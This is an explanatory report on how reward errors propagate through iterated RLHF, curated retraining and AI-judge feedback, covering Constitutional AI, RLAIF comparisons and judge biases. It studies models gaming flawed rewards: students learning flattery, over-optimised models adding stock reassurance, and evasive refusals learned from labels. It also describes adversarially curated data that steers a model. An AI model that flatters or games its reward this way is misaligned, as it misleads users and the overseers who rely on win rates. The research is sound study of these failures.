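Developers often respond to over-optimisation by collecting new labels on the current student's answers, training a new reward model and continuing. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case by assuming that α and γ stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. Splitting the same total distance into k rounds then adds γ · d · log k to the final gold score. This recovers some of the loss from unfamiliar answers but leaves the loss from noise unchanged.

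*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the idea on small models over four rounds, using fresh labels from a larger reward model each time. The gap between the trained reward model's score and the larger model's "gold" score shrank each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The model that each round started from made a large difference. The most robust method restarted from the original model in every round and trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. Students that continued from the previous round's policy had trouble recovering from early over-optimisation. When they always continued from the latest policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

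Fresh labels help in these experiments because they come from the gold model, which is correct by definition. Fresh labels from a biased teacher would correct the reward model's mistakes about the teacher's preferences, but they would leave the teacher's own δ in place.

### Many rounds against the same judge

Suppose now that the judge never changes, and each round starts from the previous round's policy and measures the penalty from there. The first round multiplies π0 by exp((R + δ)/β). The second multiplies the result by the same factor again, and after n rounds the policy is

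πn(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(n(R(y) + δ(y)) / β).

Ten rounds at β = 1 thus have the same effect as one round with a very weak penalty (β = 0.1), even though each round looks cautious compared with the one before.

| Rounds | Flattery, continual training, flattery overvalued by 1.2 | Flattery, restarting each round, same judge | Flattery, continual training, flattery overvalued by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 45% |
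| 2 | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| 5 | 73% | 55% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 55% | 12% |
| 20 | 98% | 55% | 2% |

The reward error is the same in every row, so all the growth is in the student's behaviour. The last column shows that repeated training also amplifies the judge's correct rankings. A judge that overvalues flattery by only 0.8 still ranks the plain answer first, so repeated training on its rewards nearly eliminates flattery.

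Restarting keeps flattery at 55% because the student never moves more than one step from π0. A developer can keep the latest weights and get the same protection by always measuring the penalty from the original model. The best policy is then the same as after one round, whichever weights training starts from. With no penalty, as in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the best policy under the formula is to always give the highest-scoring answer, and the result depends on when training ends.

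### When the student becomes the next judge

In a chain of teachers the judge changes too, so δ itself can change. A simple recursion illustrates the possibilities:

δ(next) = a · δ + b,

where a is the share of the error that passes to the next generation and b is the new error that each generation adds. The numbers below are invented, and they start from the flattering teacher's error of 1.2.

| a | b | Error after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | Pattern |
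|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.001 | Fades |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.20 | Fades to a floor |
| 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | Persists |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 2.20 | Grows steadily |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.44 | 2.99 | 7.43 | Grows ever faster |

When a is below 1, the first teacher's mistake eventually stops mattering and the error settles at b/(1 − a). When a is exactly 1, even a small new error b in each generation adds up without limit. In the business-plan example, the plain answer ranks first when the error is below 1, so a single generation is enough to correct the ranking in the first two rows.

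In a real chain, the value of a may differ between traits and between training methods. The experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) suggest that copying loses part of a trait each time, while continual preference training can make the trait grow.

### Retraining on selected outputs

An error can also build up without a reward model or reinforcement learning, if something selects which outputs the next model learns from. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like. Developers can then train later models on the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop. In each round, the current model produces K outputs, a curator picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and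 the next model learns to reproduce the picks.

As K becomes very large, each round multiplies the model's probabilities by exp(r), then rescales them to sum to 1. So t rounds of selecting and copying have the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t, although nobody computes a reward or a penalty. A smaller K slows the process. If the flattering teacher picks from only two answers, flattery rises from 50% to 52.5% in the first round instead of 55%, and reaches 73% after ten rounds instead of 88%.

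Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r), where r is the reward, rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much exp(r) varies between outputs. In the long run only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to each other as in the first model. The proof assumes that the reward is bounded and never changes, that each model reproduces its training data perfectly, and that the first model already gives some probability to the best outputs. It doesn't assume that r matches what people want, so if r = R + δ, where R is what people want and δ is the error, the loop is guaranteed to optimise the sum of the two.

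Their experiments with small images in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, show how a reward can introduce an unintended preference. In one test, the reward was an image classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more and more uneven over the rounds.

Mixing original data into every round limits the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected reward still ends up above its starting level, and that the KL divergence from the original data stays bounded if the share of selected outputs is small enough. In the flattery example, suppose half of each round's data comes from the original even split and half from the teacher's picks out of a very large pool. Flattery then settles at about 55%. A fixed share of original data therefore stops flattery from growing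 further, but doesn't bring it down to the 27% that a single round with an accurate judge would produce.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study what happens when some curators have a different goal from the users. They were thinking of saboteurs paid by a rival company, but the same mathematics applies to an AI judge with a reward error. If the two groups' exponentiated rewards have a positive covariance across the model's outputs, the users' expected reward still rises. If the covariance is negative, the rise is no longer guaranteed. Adding original data doesn't restore the guarantee, because it pulls the model towards the original distribution rather than towards what users prefer.

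In their image experiment, users ranked the ten classes in a fixed order. With honest curation, the model produced more and more of the favourite class. When the researchers reversed the labels on a carefully chosen 20% of pairs, the model ended up producing mostly images from the least favoured classes. Reversing a random 20% did much less damage. Results fluctuated between runs, but the model still produced a reasonable share of the favourites. Errors in a consistent direction do more harm than random ones, as with bias and noise in human and AI labels.

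Curators with opposing preferences can also cancel each other out. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), curators of one image model favoured warm colours and curators of another favoured cool ones. In one setting where the models trained heavily on each other's images, both ended up producing colours close to those in the original data, which satisfied neither group.

### A developer and the public

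Developers often select which model outputs to train on, and people then select which results to share or upvote. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a loop between an owner and the public. The owner selects from the model's outputs, the next model trains on that selection, and the public selects from the next model's outputs. The public's picks join the data for the next round. Both choose by the same probabilistic rule as in Ferbach's model, each with its own fixed reward.

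The outcome depends on how far their favourite outputs overlap:

- If owner and public have the same favourites, only those survive. Agreement makes the loss of variety faster.
- If their favourites overlap in part, only the shared ones survive.
- If they have no favourites in common, the owner's favourites survive, and the public can choose only among those.

An AI judge that filters training data is in the owner's position. Suppose the answers the judge rates highest are all flattering, while the answers users like most are all plain. The theory then predicts that users will end up choosing only among flattering answers.

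Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. When the two sides have different favourites, no loop of this kind can keep some of the outputs that only one side likes best, give the two sides equal influence, and reach a final result that doesn't depend on the first model, all three at once. A developer who doesn't want the final result to depend on the first model's errors must therefore give up variety or equal influence.

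The owner's advantage depends on the strong assumption that each new model matches the owner's selection exactly. If both selections fed fully into every generation, with large pools to choose from, the two weights would multiply to exp(t(r_owner + r_public)) after t rounds. The outputs with the highest combined reward would dominate, and it wouldn't matter who chose first. The experimental evidence on conflicting preferences is also weak. In a test with the small language model GPT-2, where the owner wanted shorter answers than the public, the average length settled at around four words. But the paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it is hard to tell whose preference prevailed.

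### A chain of learners that returns to its prior

In the theories so far, a judge evaluates the policy or data that each generation passes on. Iterated learning, a model from research on how languages change, works differently. Each learner sees a few examples from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the learners' prior, which is what they believed before seeing any examples, regardless of what the first teacher taught.

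Zhu and Griffiths (2024) set out the theory's assumptions in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. All learners have the same prior and the same understanding of how examples arise. Each learner chooses a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability given the examples the learner has seen, and then generates new examples honestly from that hypothesis.

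Suppose every learner starts with a 30% belief that the right policy is to flatter and a 70% belief that it is to be plain. Each sees a single example, which matches its teacher's policy 90% of the time. If the first teacher's policy is to flatter, the chance that a learner adopts flattery is 72% in the first generation, 55% in the second, 35% in the fifth and 30% in the tenth. This is the recursion above applied to the chance of flattery, with a ≈ 0.6 and b ≈ 0.12. With three examples per learner, the chance is still 51% after ten generations, because each learner is more likely to adopt its teacher's policy, but it eventually falls to 30% as well.

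A chain that starts with a perfectly honest teacher also ends up with 30% flattery, because the first teacher's influence fades whether it was good or bad. For language models, the prior would be something like the pretrained model's leanings, together with whatever is easy to learn with the training method. If those leanings favour flattery, correcting the first teacher will have no lasting effect.

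Zhu and Griffiths ran such chains with GPT-4, using prompts and no further training. In one task, the model saw the results of ten coin flips, estimated the chance of heads, and then saw ten new flips generated using that estimate. The chains started at 30%, 50% or 70%, but the estimates drifted towards 0 or 100%, as they do when people perform a similar task. The drift revealed a bias towards extreme values that would be hard to see in a single answer.

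It is less clear that the theorem applies to models that learn through training. Zhu and Griffiths warn that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and small departures from the ideal can change the result. If each learner in the flattery example adopted the more likely hypothesis, the chain would settle at 50% instead of at the prior. Continual training also breaks the assumption of a shared prior, because each generation starts with the tendencies its predecessor acquired.

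### Losing rare answers is a different problem

The best-known warning about training models on the output of earlier models concerns model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such models gradually lose information about improbable events and produce less varied output, and that the damage lasts.

Chance alone can make a correct answer disappear over generations. Suppose a model gives an unusual but correct answer 1% of the time, and the next model learns from 100 of its answers. There is a 37% chance that the unusual answer isn't among them. If it isn't, a student that copies its data perfectly will never give that answer, and neither will its successors. After ten such generations, the answer has disappeared in more than 80% of chains of models.

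Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse depends on replacing the old data with the new. Developers can prevent it by keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it. Ferbach and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed mixture of real and generated data with no selection. Repeated retraining converges back to the best fit to the real data if the first model is near that best fit and the best fit is close enough to the real data. How close it must be depends on the share of generated data in the mixture.

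Unlike reward error, collapse requires no judge or mistaken preference, so it can happen to a model with perfect values. It also has no consistent direction. Averaged over many chains, the unusual answer's share stays at 1%, because the few chains in which it becomes common balance the many in which it vanishes. A reward error, however, pushes every chain the same way. Either problem can occur without the other, since a model can lose its rare answers and still rank the rest correctly, or keep its full range of answers and prefer the wrong ones.

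The two problems therefore have different remedies. Keeping the original data preserves rare answers, but it corrects a reward error only to the extent that the data reflects what people want. Still, one problem can make the other harder to fix. After 20 rounds of continual training with the flattering judge, the plain answer's share falls to about 2%. A sample of 100 answers then has a 16% chance of missing it, and once it is gone, even a perfect judge cannot select it.

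### When each theory predicts growth, persistence or fading

In theory, the same flattering teacher should lead to opposite results under continual training and iterated learning. In continual training, each student starts from the previous policy and the judge's feedback moves it further in the same direction, so flattery should grow over generations. In iterated learning, each student starts from the same prior and sees only a few examples, so it should stay close to that prior.

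| Process | The error grows if | The error persists if | The error fades if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a fixed judge | The judge ranks the wrong answer first and each round builds on the last | Each round restarts, or the developer always measures the penalty from the original model | The judge ranks the right answer first and each round builds on the last |
| Retraining on selected outputs | Selection favours the error and no original data remains | Every round includes a fixed share of original data | Selection favours the right answer |
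| Owner and public | The surviving favourites all contain the error | Favourites with and without the error survive together | The surviving favourites are free of the error |
| Iterated learning | The shared prior favours the error more than the first teacher did | The first teacher already matched the prior | The shared prior favours the error less than the first teacher did |
| Copying without selection | Chance happens to favour it | Developers keep the original data and the error was already in it | The error is rare and chance removes it |

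## How well does AI feedback do in place of human feedback?

AI judges can replace human judges only if the two usually pick the same answers. It also matters what the student model learns when they disagree. Researchers began to measure this in 2022, when Anthropic published the first experiments with reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix a problem caused by human feedback. Anthropic's earlier assistant often answered sensitive questions with evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", because the crowdworkers who labelled its answers had rewarded evasion. The team wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why, and wanted to train it without any human labels for harm.

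They started from a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. Training then had a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. The supervised stage went as follows:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The developers ask the model to criticise its own answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
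3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique. Critique and revision then repeat, with a new principle each time, until there are four revisions.
4. The developers fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers from the helpful model.

The reinforcement learning stage follows RLHF but changes who does the labelling:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
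2. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, both answers and a randomly drawn principle. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
3. The feedback model's probabilities for the two options become the preference label. If it gives one answer 70%, the label is 70:30 and not an outright win.
4. The developers train a preference model (their name for a reward model) on these labels together with human labels for helpfulness.
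5. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to score highly with the preference model.

The experiment replaced people only in comparing answers for harm. People still wrote the principles, which Bai and colleagues say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, and the worked examples that showed the models how to criticise, revise and judge. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the helpful model that wrote the critiques had itself been trained using human labels.

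The critiques were often wrong. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first revision turns the model's advice into a refusal that mentions food banks. The third critique calls for a statement that theft is illegal, which the answer already includes. The fourth is that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, though nobody has mentioned a child, and the last revision removes the statement. A student trained on such revisions also learns the results of these misjudgements.

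The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness score from a preference model trained on human labels, while the helpfulness score fell. Bai and colleagues warn that these scores become less reliable as they get higher. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

### Confident labels and over-training

The team also tried chain-of-thought labelling, in which the feedback model writes out its reasoning before choosing. This made large models noticeably more accurate on 438 test comparisons, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on human labels.

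The reasoning created a new problem. It usually included a verdict, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 even in unclear cases. Under the standard formula for fitting reward models, a 99% label implies a gap of 4.6 points between two answers, and a 60% label implies a gap of 0.4. Students trained on the overconfident labels learned to give more extreme answers. The team therefore clamped every label to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the verdict but removes most of the confidence. A looser clamp of 20–80% helped less.

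Training for too long still led to over-optimisation. Some models became too harsh, and others told almost everyone who sent a harmful prompt that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model presumably scored this reassurance highly each time, so the student learned to add it everywhere. Bai and colleagues got better answers by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and drawing on all 16 principles instead of one.

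### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers then talked to two models at a time and chose the better reply at each turn. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, ratings used in chess, where the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins. The models trained with AI feedback were significantly less harmful than those trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harm, and they lost little helpfulness. The model trained only by supervised fine-tuning on the revisions was less harmful than the purely helpful model but more harmful than the one trained on human harm labels.

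Human feedback did worse partly because the developers had changed their minds about what they wanted, so the result doesn't show that the AI judge was better than the human judges at the same job. In the new tests, the team told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The earlier human labels were collected without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably taught their model to be evasive. With a constitution, the developers could act on the change by editing a few sentences, whereas human feedback would have required tens of thousands of new labels.

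### AI labels against human labels

A fairer test uses the same training for both kinds of label. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) did this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained copies of a small model, PaLM 2 XS, on either human preference labels or labels from the much larger PaLM 2 L. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation and holding a harmless one. They compared the trained models with a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning, and people judged all the results.

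| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback beats the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback beats the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback beats human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from a same-size labeller beats the baseline | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scoring by a same-size model beats the baseline | 74% | 66% |

The small differences between AI and human feedback in the table are not statistically significant. In the conversations that tested harmlessness, raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the baseline.

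The large AI labeller agreed with human labels on 78% of summaries, compared with about 73–77% agreement between people on that dataset. This comparison may favour the AI labeller, because Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which annotators were highly confident, and those are presumably easier. The highest agreement was 69% for helpful conversation and 72% for harmless conversation.

Labels from the smallest model agreed with people on only 62.7% of summaries, yet the student trained on them did nearly as well as the one trained on the large model's labels. One possible reason is that many of the small model's mistakes were random and cancelled out over thousands of pairs. Label quality still seems to matter, since in a separate comparison of two students, the one trained on more accurate labels won significantly more often.

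Lee and colleagues also tried direct scoring, which avoids a reward model's growing errors by not using one. During training, the AI labeller rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller gives each one, and then rescaled. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those from ordinary same-size RLAIF 60% of the time. But the student still optimises for the labeller's own reward error, δ.

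Both AI and human feedback made students' answers longer, which may have swayed the raters. After the researchers adjusted for length, students trained on either kind of feedback still beat the baseline on the main tasks, but neither kind gave a meaningful improvement on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences.

The students also had different faults. Some summaries from the human-feedback model invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author. Several from the AI-feedback model ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post had asked nothing like that. A check of 70 examples found no significant difference in overall quality. Lee and colleagues warn that a labeller's biases could pass to the student and become stronger.

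### Copying the judge instead

Many open models of the time learned first from example answers written by GPT-3.5, then from preference labels supplied by the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the second step looked effective mainly because GPT-4 was a better teacher.

The researchers first reproduced the usual gains from AI feedback. After fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers, preference training with GPT-4's labels could raise a model's win rate by more than 10 points, although Llama 7B gained much less. They then fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts, without preference training. Every base model did at least as well this way. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, preference training added little or nothing. The pattern was the same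 with Claude as the teacher.

A small simulation suggests why. It has 100 possible answers, with the teacher's typical answer around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Preference training has little to amplify if the student hardly ever gives a good answer, but copying the teacher avoids this problem. In the simulation, copying led to a higher average reward than preference training on 500,000 pairs, even though all the pairs were labelled using the true reward. Sharma and colleagues note that preference training might do better if the student's own samples included answers better than the teacher's.

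They don't extend the conclusion to human feedback, because human preferences may contain something that example answers written by people lack. A strong language model, unlike a person, can write good answers at least as easily as it can judge them.

GPT-4 or Claude, rather than people, supplied the preference labels and later picked the winners, using the same instructions both times. This overlap should have favoured preference training, which makes its failure to win more convincing. But it also means the results measure how closely each model's answers matched the judge's preferences. If GPT-4 overvalued long answers, models trained with either method would have scored higher for learning to write them.

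### More wins, fewer satisfactory answers

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent trained a 13-billion-parameter model on preference labels from GPT-3.5. About 20 human annotators then compared its answers with the starting model's on 240 prompts. They also marked each answer as satisfactory or not, and a satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and helpful.

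| Model | Wins against the starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 62.9% |
| AI feedback, early in training | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| AI feedback, middle of training | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| AI feedback, late in training | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Hybrid method, middle of training | 56.9% | 65.0% |

By the middle of training, human annotators preferred the trained model's answers more often but found fewer of them satisfactory. Most of the wins came from answers that were already satisfactory and had become more detailed or better presented. The extra detail also introduced mistakes. When a user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave only that line. The trained model added a long commentary that described the poem inaccurately, and the annotators marked its answer unsatisfactory.

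The labels explain much of this. GPT-3.5's labels matched people's on 78% of open questions, but on only 56% of maths problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, which is no better than chance. It tended to reward detail and style when correctness should have come first.

In the hybrid method, the labeller first checks each final answer against a reference solution, then compares the reasoning behind the correct ones. Accuracy rose to 80% in maths and 82% in multiple choice. The improvement came from the supplied reference solutions, which gave the labeller information about the true objective that the AI judge didn't have.

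The human evaluation was small. The fall in satisfaction amounts to 11 prompts out of 240, and the hybrid method's gain to five. But standard benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding show the same pattern more clearly. The average score fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 steps of training on the basic labels, and stayed at 47.3 with the hybrid ones.

### What newer comparisons have found

These early results came from judges that are weak by today's standards, and a current model would do far better than chance on the multiple-choice questions. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about what human labels still add and whether they are worth the price.

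AI labels now easily outperform human labels bought for the same money. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of preference data at equal budgets, whereas earlier studies had usually compared equal numbers of labels. AI-generated data achieved high win rates for as little as $200–$400. On helpfulness, human data caught up only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and on summarisation it didn't catch up at any budget tested. One widely used set of human preferences also did much worse than another, even after the researchers removed duplicates and restricted the subject matter, so how well AI feedback compares with human feedback depends partly on which human data is used.

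The quality of human labels depends heavily on how the labellers work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on several benchmarks and used different labellers to select additional training data. A group of AI judges working alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while human labellers raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, and people who also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed added 1.1. People who followed a strict procedure with search engines and AI assistants, but still made the final decision themselves, added 3.2.

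The best "human" labels in that experiment were thus partly the work of AI. AI judges, in turn, gained 0.9 points when they saw similar examples that people had labelled. These figures come from a single round of selection and measure the reward model, not a chatbot trained with it. They don't contradict Banerjee's result, because Liu's team tested what better labels add to a large pool that models had already largely labelled, not how much improvement a dollar buys.

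AI judges may also exaggerate how much a student has improved. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four AI judges compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. Each preferred the trained version in 57–62% of cases and the original in fewer than 17%. Human annotators also favoured the trained version, but less often. Their majority verdict went to the trained version in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. The annotators weren't experts, and the paper treats the exercise as a rough check.

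Small models benefit less from judging their own outputs. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B and reports a 40% improvement in harmlessness, a 9% fall in helpfulness and signs of model collapse. The paper attributes the collapse to revisions too poor to learn from. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tried self-critique on several small models. Only one, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1, consistently turned blunt refusals into polite explanations.

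### Why can a model's judgment improve its own behaviour?

In Lee's test of direct scoring on helpful conversations, the judge and the starting student were exactly the same model, and it improved by learning from its own ratings. It is puzzling that the model gave bad answers if it could already tell them from good ones. For proofs and computer programs, the familiar explanation is that checking an answer is easier than finding it. It is less clear that this applies to values, because a harmless answer is usually no harder to write than a harmful one.

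Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, suggests that a model learns a good deal about human values from its pretraining text but makes little use of that knowledge when it writes. Most of the text has nothing to do with ethics, so predicting the next word seldom requires knowledge of values. When the model makes judgments using a constitution, it draws on this knowledge because the constitution refers to values directly. Training on those judgments then leads the model to use the knowledge in its writing. Young calls this the latent value hypothesis.

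The mathematical version represents each answer by a list of numbers, h, which stands for the network's internal activity as it processes the prompt and the answer. It then uses three directions in the space of such lists:

- The true safety of an answer is S = ⟨h, v\*⟩ + ε, where ε is random noise.
- The model's tendency to write an answer is log P = ⟨h, w⟩ + a constant.
- Under constitution c, the model judges answer 1 better than answer 2 with probability σ(⟨h₁ − h₂, v_c⟩).

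The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, which measures how far h extends in a given direction. The constitution acts as a projection because the judgment depends only on how far each answer's h extends along v_c.

In the formula for the ideal RLHF policy, the reward r is now ⟨h, v_c⟩. Taking logarithms gives

log P(after training) = ⟨h, w + λv_c⟩ + a constant, with λ = 1/β.

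Training therefore adds the judge's direction to the writer's. In Young's two-dimensional example, the safety direction is v\* = (1, 0), the writer's direction is w = (0.1, 0.995), and the judge's direction under the constitution is v_c = (0.95, 0.31). Before training, the writer's direction has an overlap of 0.1 with safety, where 1 means the two directions coincide. With λ = 1, the sum is (1.05, 1.305), and the overlap rises to 0.63.

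For a small training step, the change in average safety is approximately λ⟨Σv_c, v\*⟩, where Σ describes how the representations of the model's answers vary. Feedback helps if this number is positive. When the representations vary equally in every direction, it is positive if the angle between v_c and v\* is less than 90 degrees. This condition is easy to meet, which fits the finding that a mediocre labeller can still improve a student of its own size.

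But the condition concerns average safety, so a student can pass it and still inherit an error. Suppose h has two features, caution and flattery, which vary independently and equally. The true objective gives caution a weight of 1 and flattery a weight of −0.5, while the judge gives them 1 and +0.5. The quantity in the condition is then 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 0.5 = 0.75, which is positive, so training makes the student better on average, but it also makes the student more flattering. In the earlier notation, the reward error δ is ⟨h, v_c − v\*⟩, and it passes to the student along with the improvement. Young allows for this case when discussing several values at once, and notes that such a constitution is hard to detect because the overall signal is ambiguous.

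### The ceiling and the harmful constitution

Even the best constitution can draw out only what the representation contains. Young measures this with ρ, the correlation between true safety and the part of it that h encodes. If S has a standard deviation of σ_S, a judge that sees S perfectly and picks the better of two answers gains σ_S/√π on average over a random pick. The best possible AI judge gains ρ times as much, so the shortfall is

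(1 − ρ)σ_S/√π.

With ρ = 0.8, the AI judge gets 80% of the available gain no matter how many labels it produces. If larger models encode values better, they should also make better judges, and Lee's results for the three sizes of PaLM 2 fit this.

A constitution can also make a model worse. If it selects v_c = (−0.8, 0.6) in the two-dimensional example, the overlap between the writing direction and safety falls from 0.1 to −0.40. Developers could cause this by accident. Young suggests that principles in favour of being "edgy", "authentic" or "not preachy" might bring out attitudes from the uglier parts of the internet. Ordinary users can't exploit this weakness, because changing the constitution requires access to the training process.

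Young derives the formula for the trained policy and the condition for a small step from the linear model. The proof of the ceiling covers only a choice between two answers with normally distributed scores, and Young asserts without proof that it extends to whole policies. To show that harmful constitutions exist, Young assumes that some prompt can bring out a harmful direction.

The most important assumption for the original puzzle is that a well-designed constitution points almost exactly at v\*. This nearly assumes the answer, since the question was why a model's judgments should be better than its behaviour. Young gives no way to predict from a constitution's wording which direction it will point in.

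Some evidence suggests that real models encode values roughly linearly. Young cites experiments on 13 chat models in which a single direction, already present before safety training, controlled whether the model refused a request. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), researchers produced preference labels with a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In comparisons by four human annotators, students trained on these labels beat students trained on random labels. They also beat students trained on the original human labels under one training method, but lost to them under another. Internal activity evidently contains usable information about human preferences, although the result doesn't show that a constitution retrieves it.

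The linear model also has trouble with qualities that people want in moderation. An answer to the egg question can be too short or too long, so no single direction always leads to a better length. Young acknowledges this limit and mentions formality and assertiveness as similar cases. The paper contains no new experiments, and it leaves open whether the same constitution would keep leading to the same direction once the trained student becomes the next judge, or whether the direction would drift.

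### What human win rates can't show

Much of the case for AI feedback rests on human win rates. In Lee's experiment, people liked the two kinds of student equally well, but the students may not have been equally accurate or honest. They may also have shared a fault that the raters didn't notice or liked.

In the business-plan example, raters who shared the teacher's bias would choose the flattering answer 55% of the time instead of 27%. A student that had learned to flatter would then beat a plain-speaking one, and its reward error would appear in the results as an improvement. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) includes raters' ability to recognise good performance in its list of strong assumptions behind RLHF, and win rates depend on the same assumption.

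The wording of the question also affects what raters reveal. Li and colleagues asked people which answer they preferred and whether each answer was good enough. They discovered the loss of accuracy through the second question, and would have reported a plain success if they had asked only the first.

Agreement between raters doesn't prove that AI feedback can replace human feedback either. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% among human annotators, up to 90% between people and AI judges, and more than 90% among AI judges, and concludes that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. That may well be true, but judges that learned from similar text can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI safety testing in mental health, cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't report how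 much their raters agreed.

Rare errors are hard to see in a win rate, even when raters recognise every error. Suppose a student does as well as another model on 99% of prompts and gives a clearly worse answer on the remaining 1%. Its win rate is 49.5%, and distinguishing that from an even split with reasonable confidence would take about 40,000 comparisons. Bai and colleagues collected 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness across 24 versions of their models.

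## What systematic errors do AI judges make?

An AI judge can agree with people on most comparisons and still teach every student it trains the same error. This happens when its mistakes correlate with a feature of the answers, such as length, because the student can learn that feature. Researchers usually test for such a bias by changing one feature of an answer, or how they present it, and checking whether the verdict changes.

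### Position, length, confidence and agreement

Position bias is the easiest error to test for, because the test only requires showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked recent models to compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. Swapping the order changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. With a swing that large, a proposal that should get a 60% probability of being the better one could get 72.5% when it comes first and 47.5% when it comes second, so the order would decide the winner.

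Position bias does less harm to a student's values than its size suggests. If the developer shuffles the answers, the bias favours no particular kind and acts like random noise in the labels. It becomes systematic only when the order correlates with the content, for example if the newer model's answer always comes second.

Shuffling the answers doesn't correct a judge's bias toward longer ones. To measure this bias, researchers make an answer longer without making it better and count how often the judge picks the longer version. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applied this method to length, flattery and several other traits, and found that preference models chose the version with the exaggerated trait in more than 60% of cases. The length gaps in Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs are harder to interpret, because some of the longer answers may have been better.

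AI judges may favour answers that sound confident, which researchers can test by rewriting an answer with and without hedges. Judges may also be overconfident in their own verdicts. When a well-calibrated judge is 90% confident, people agree with it about 90% of the time. The chain-of-thought labels that Bai's team used were poorly calibrated by this measure, so the team had to clamp them to a narrower range of probabilities.

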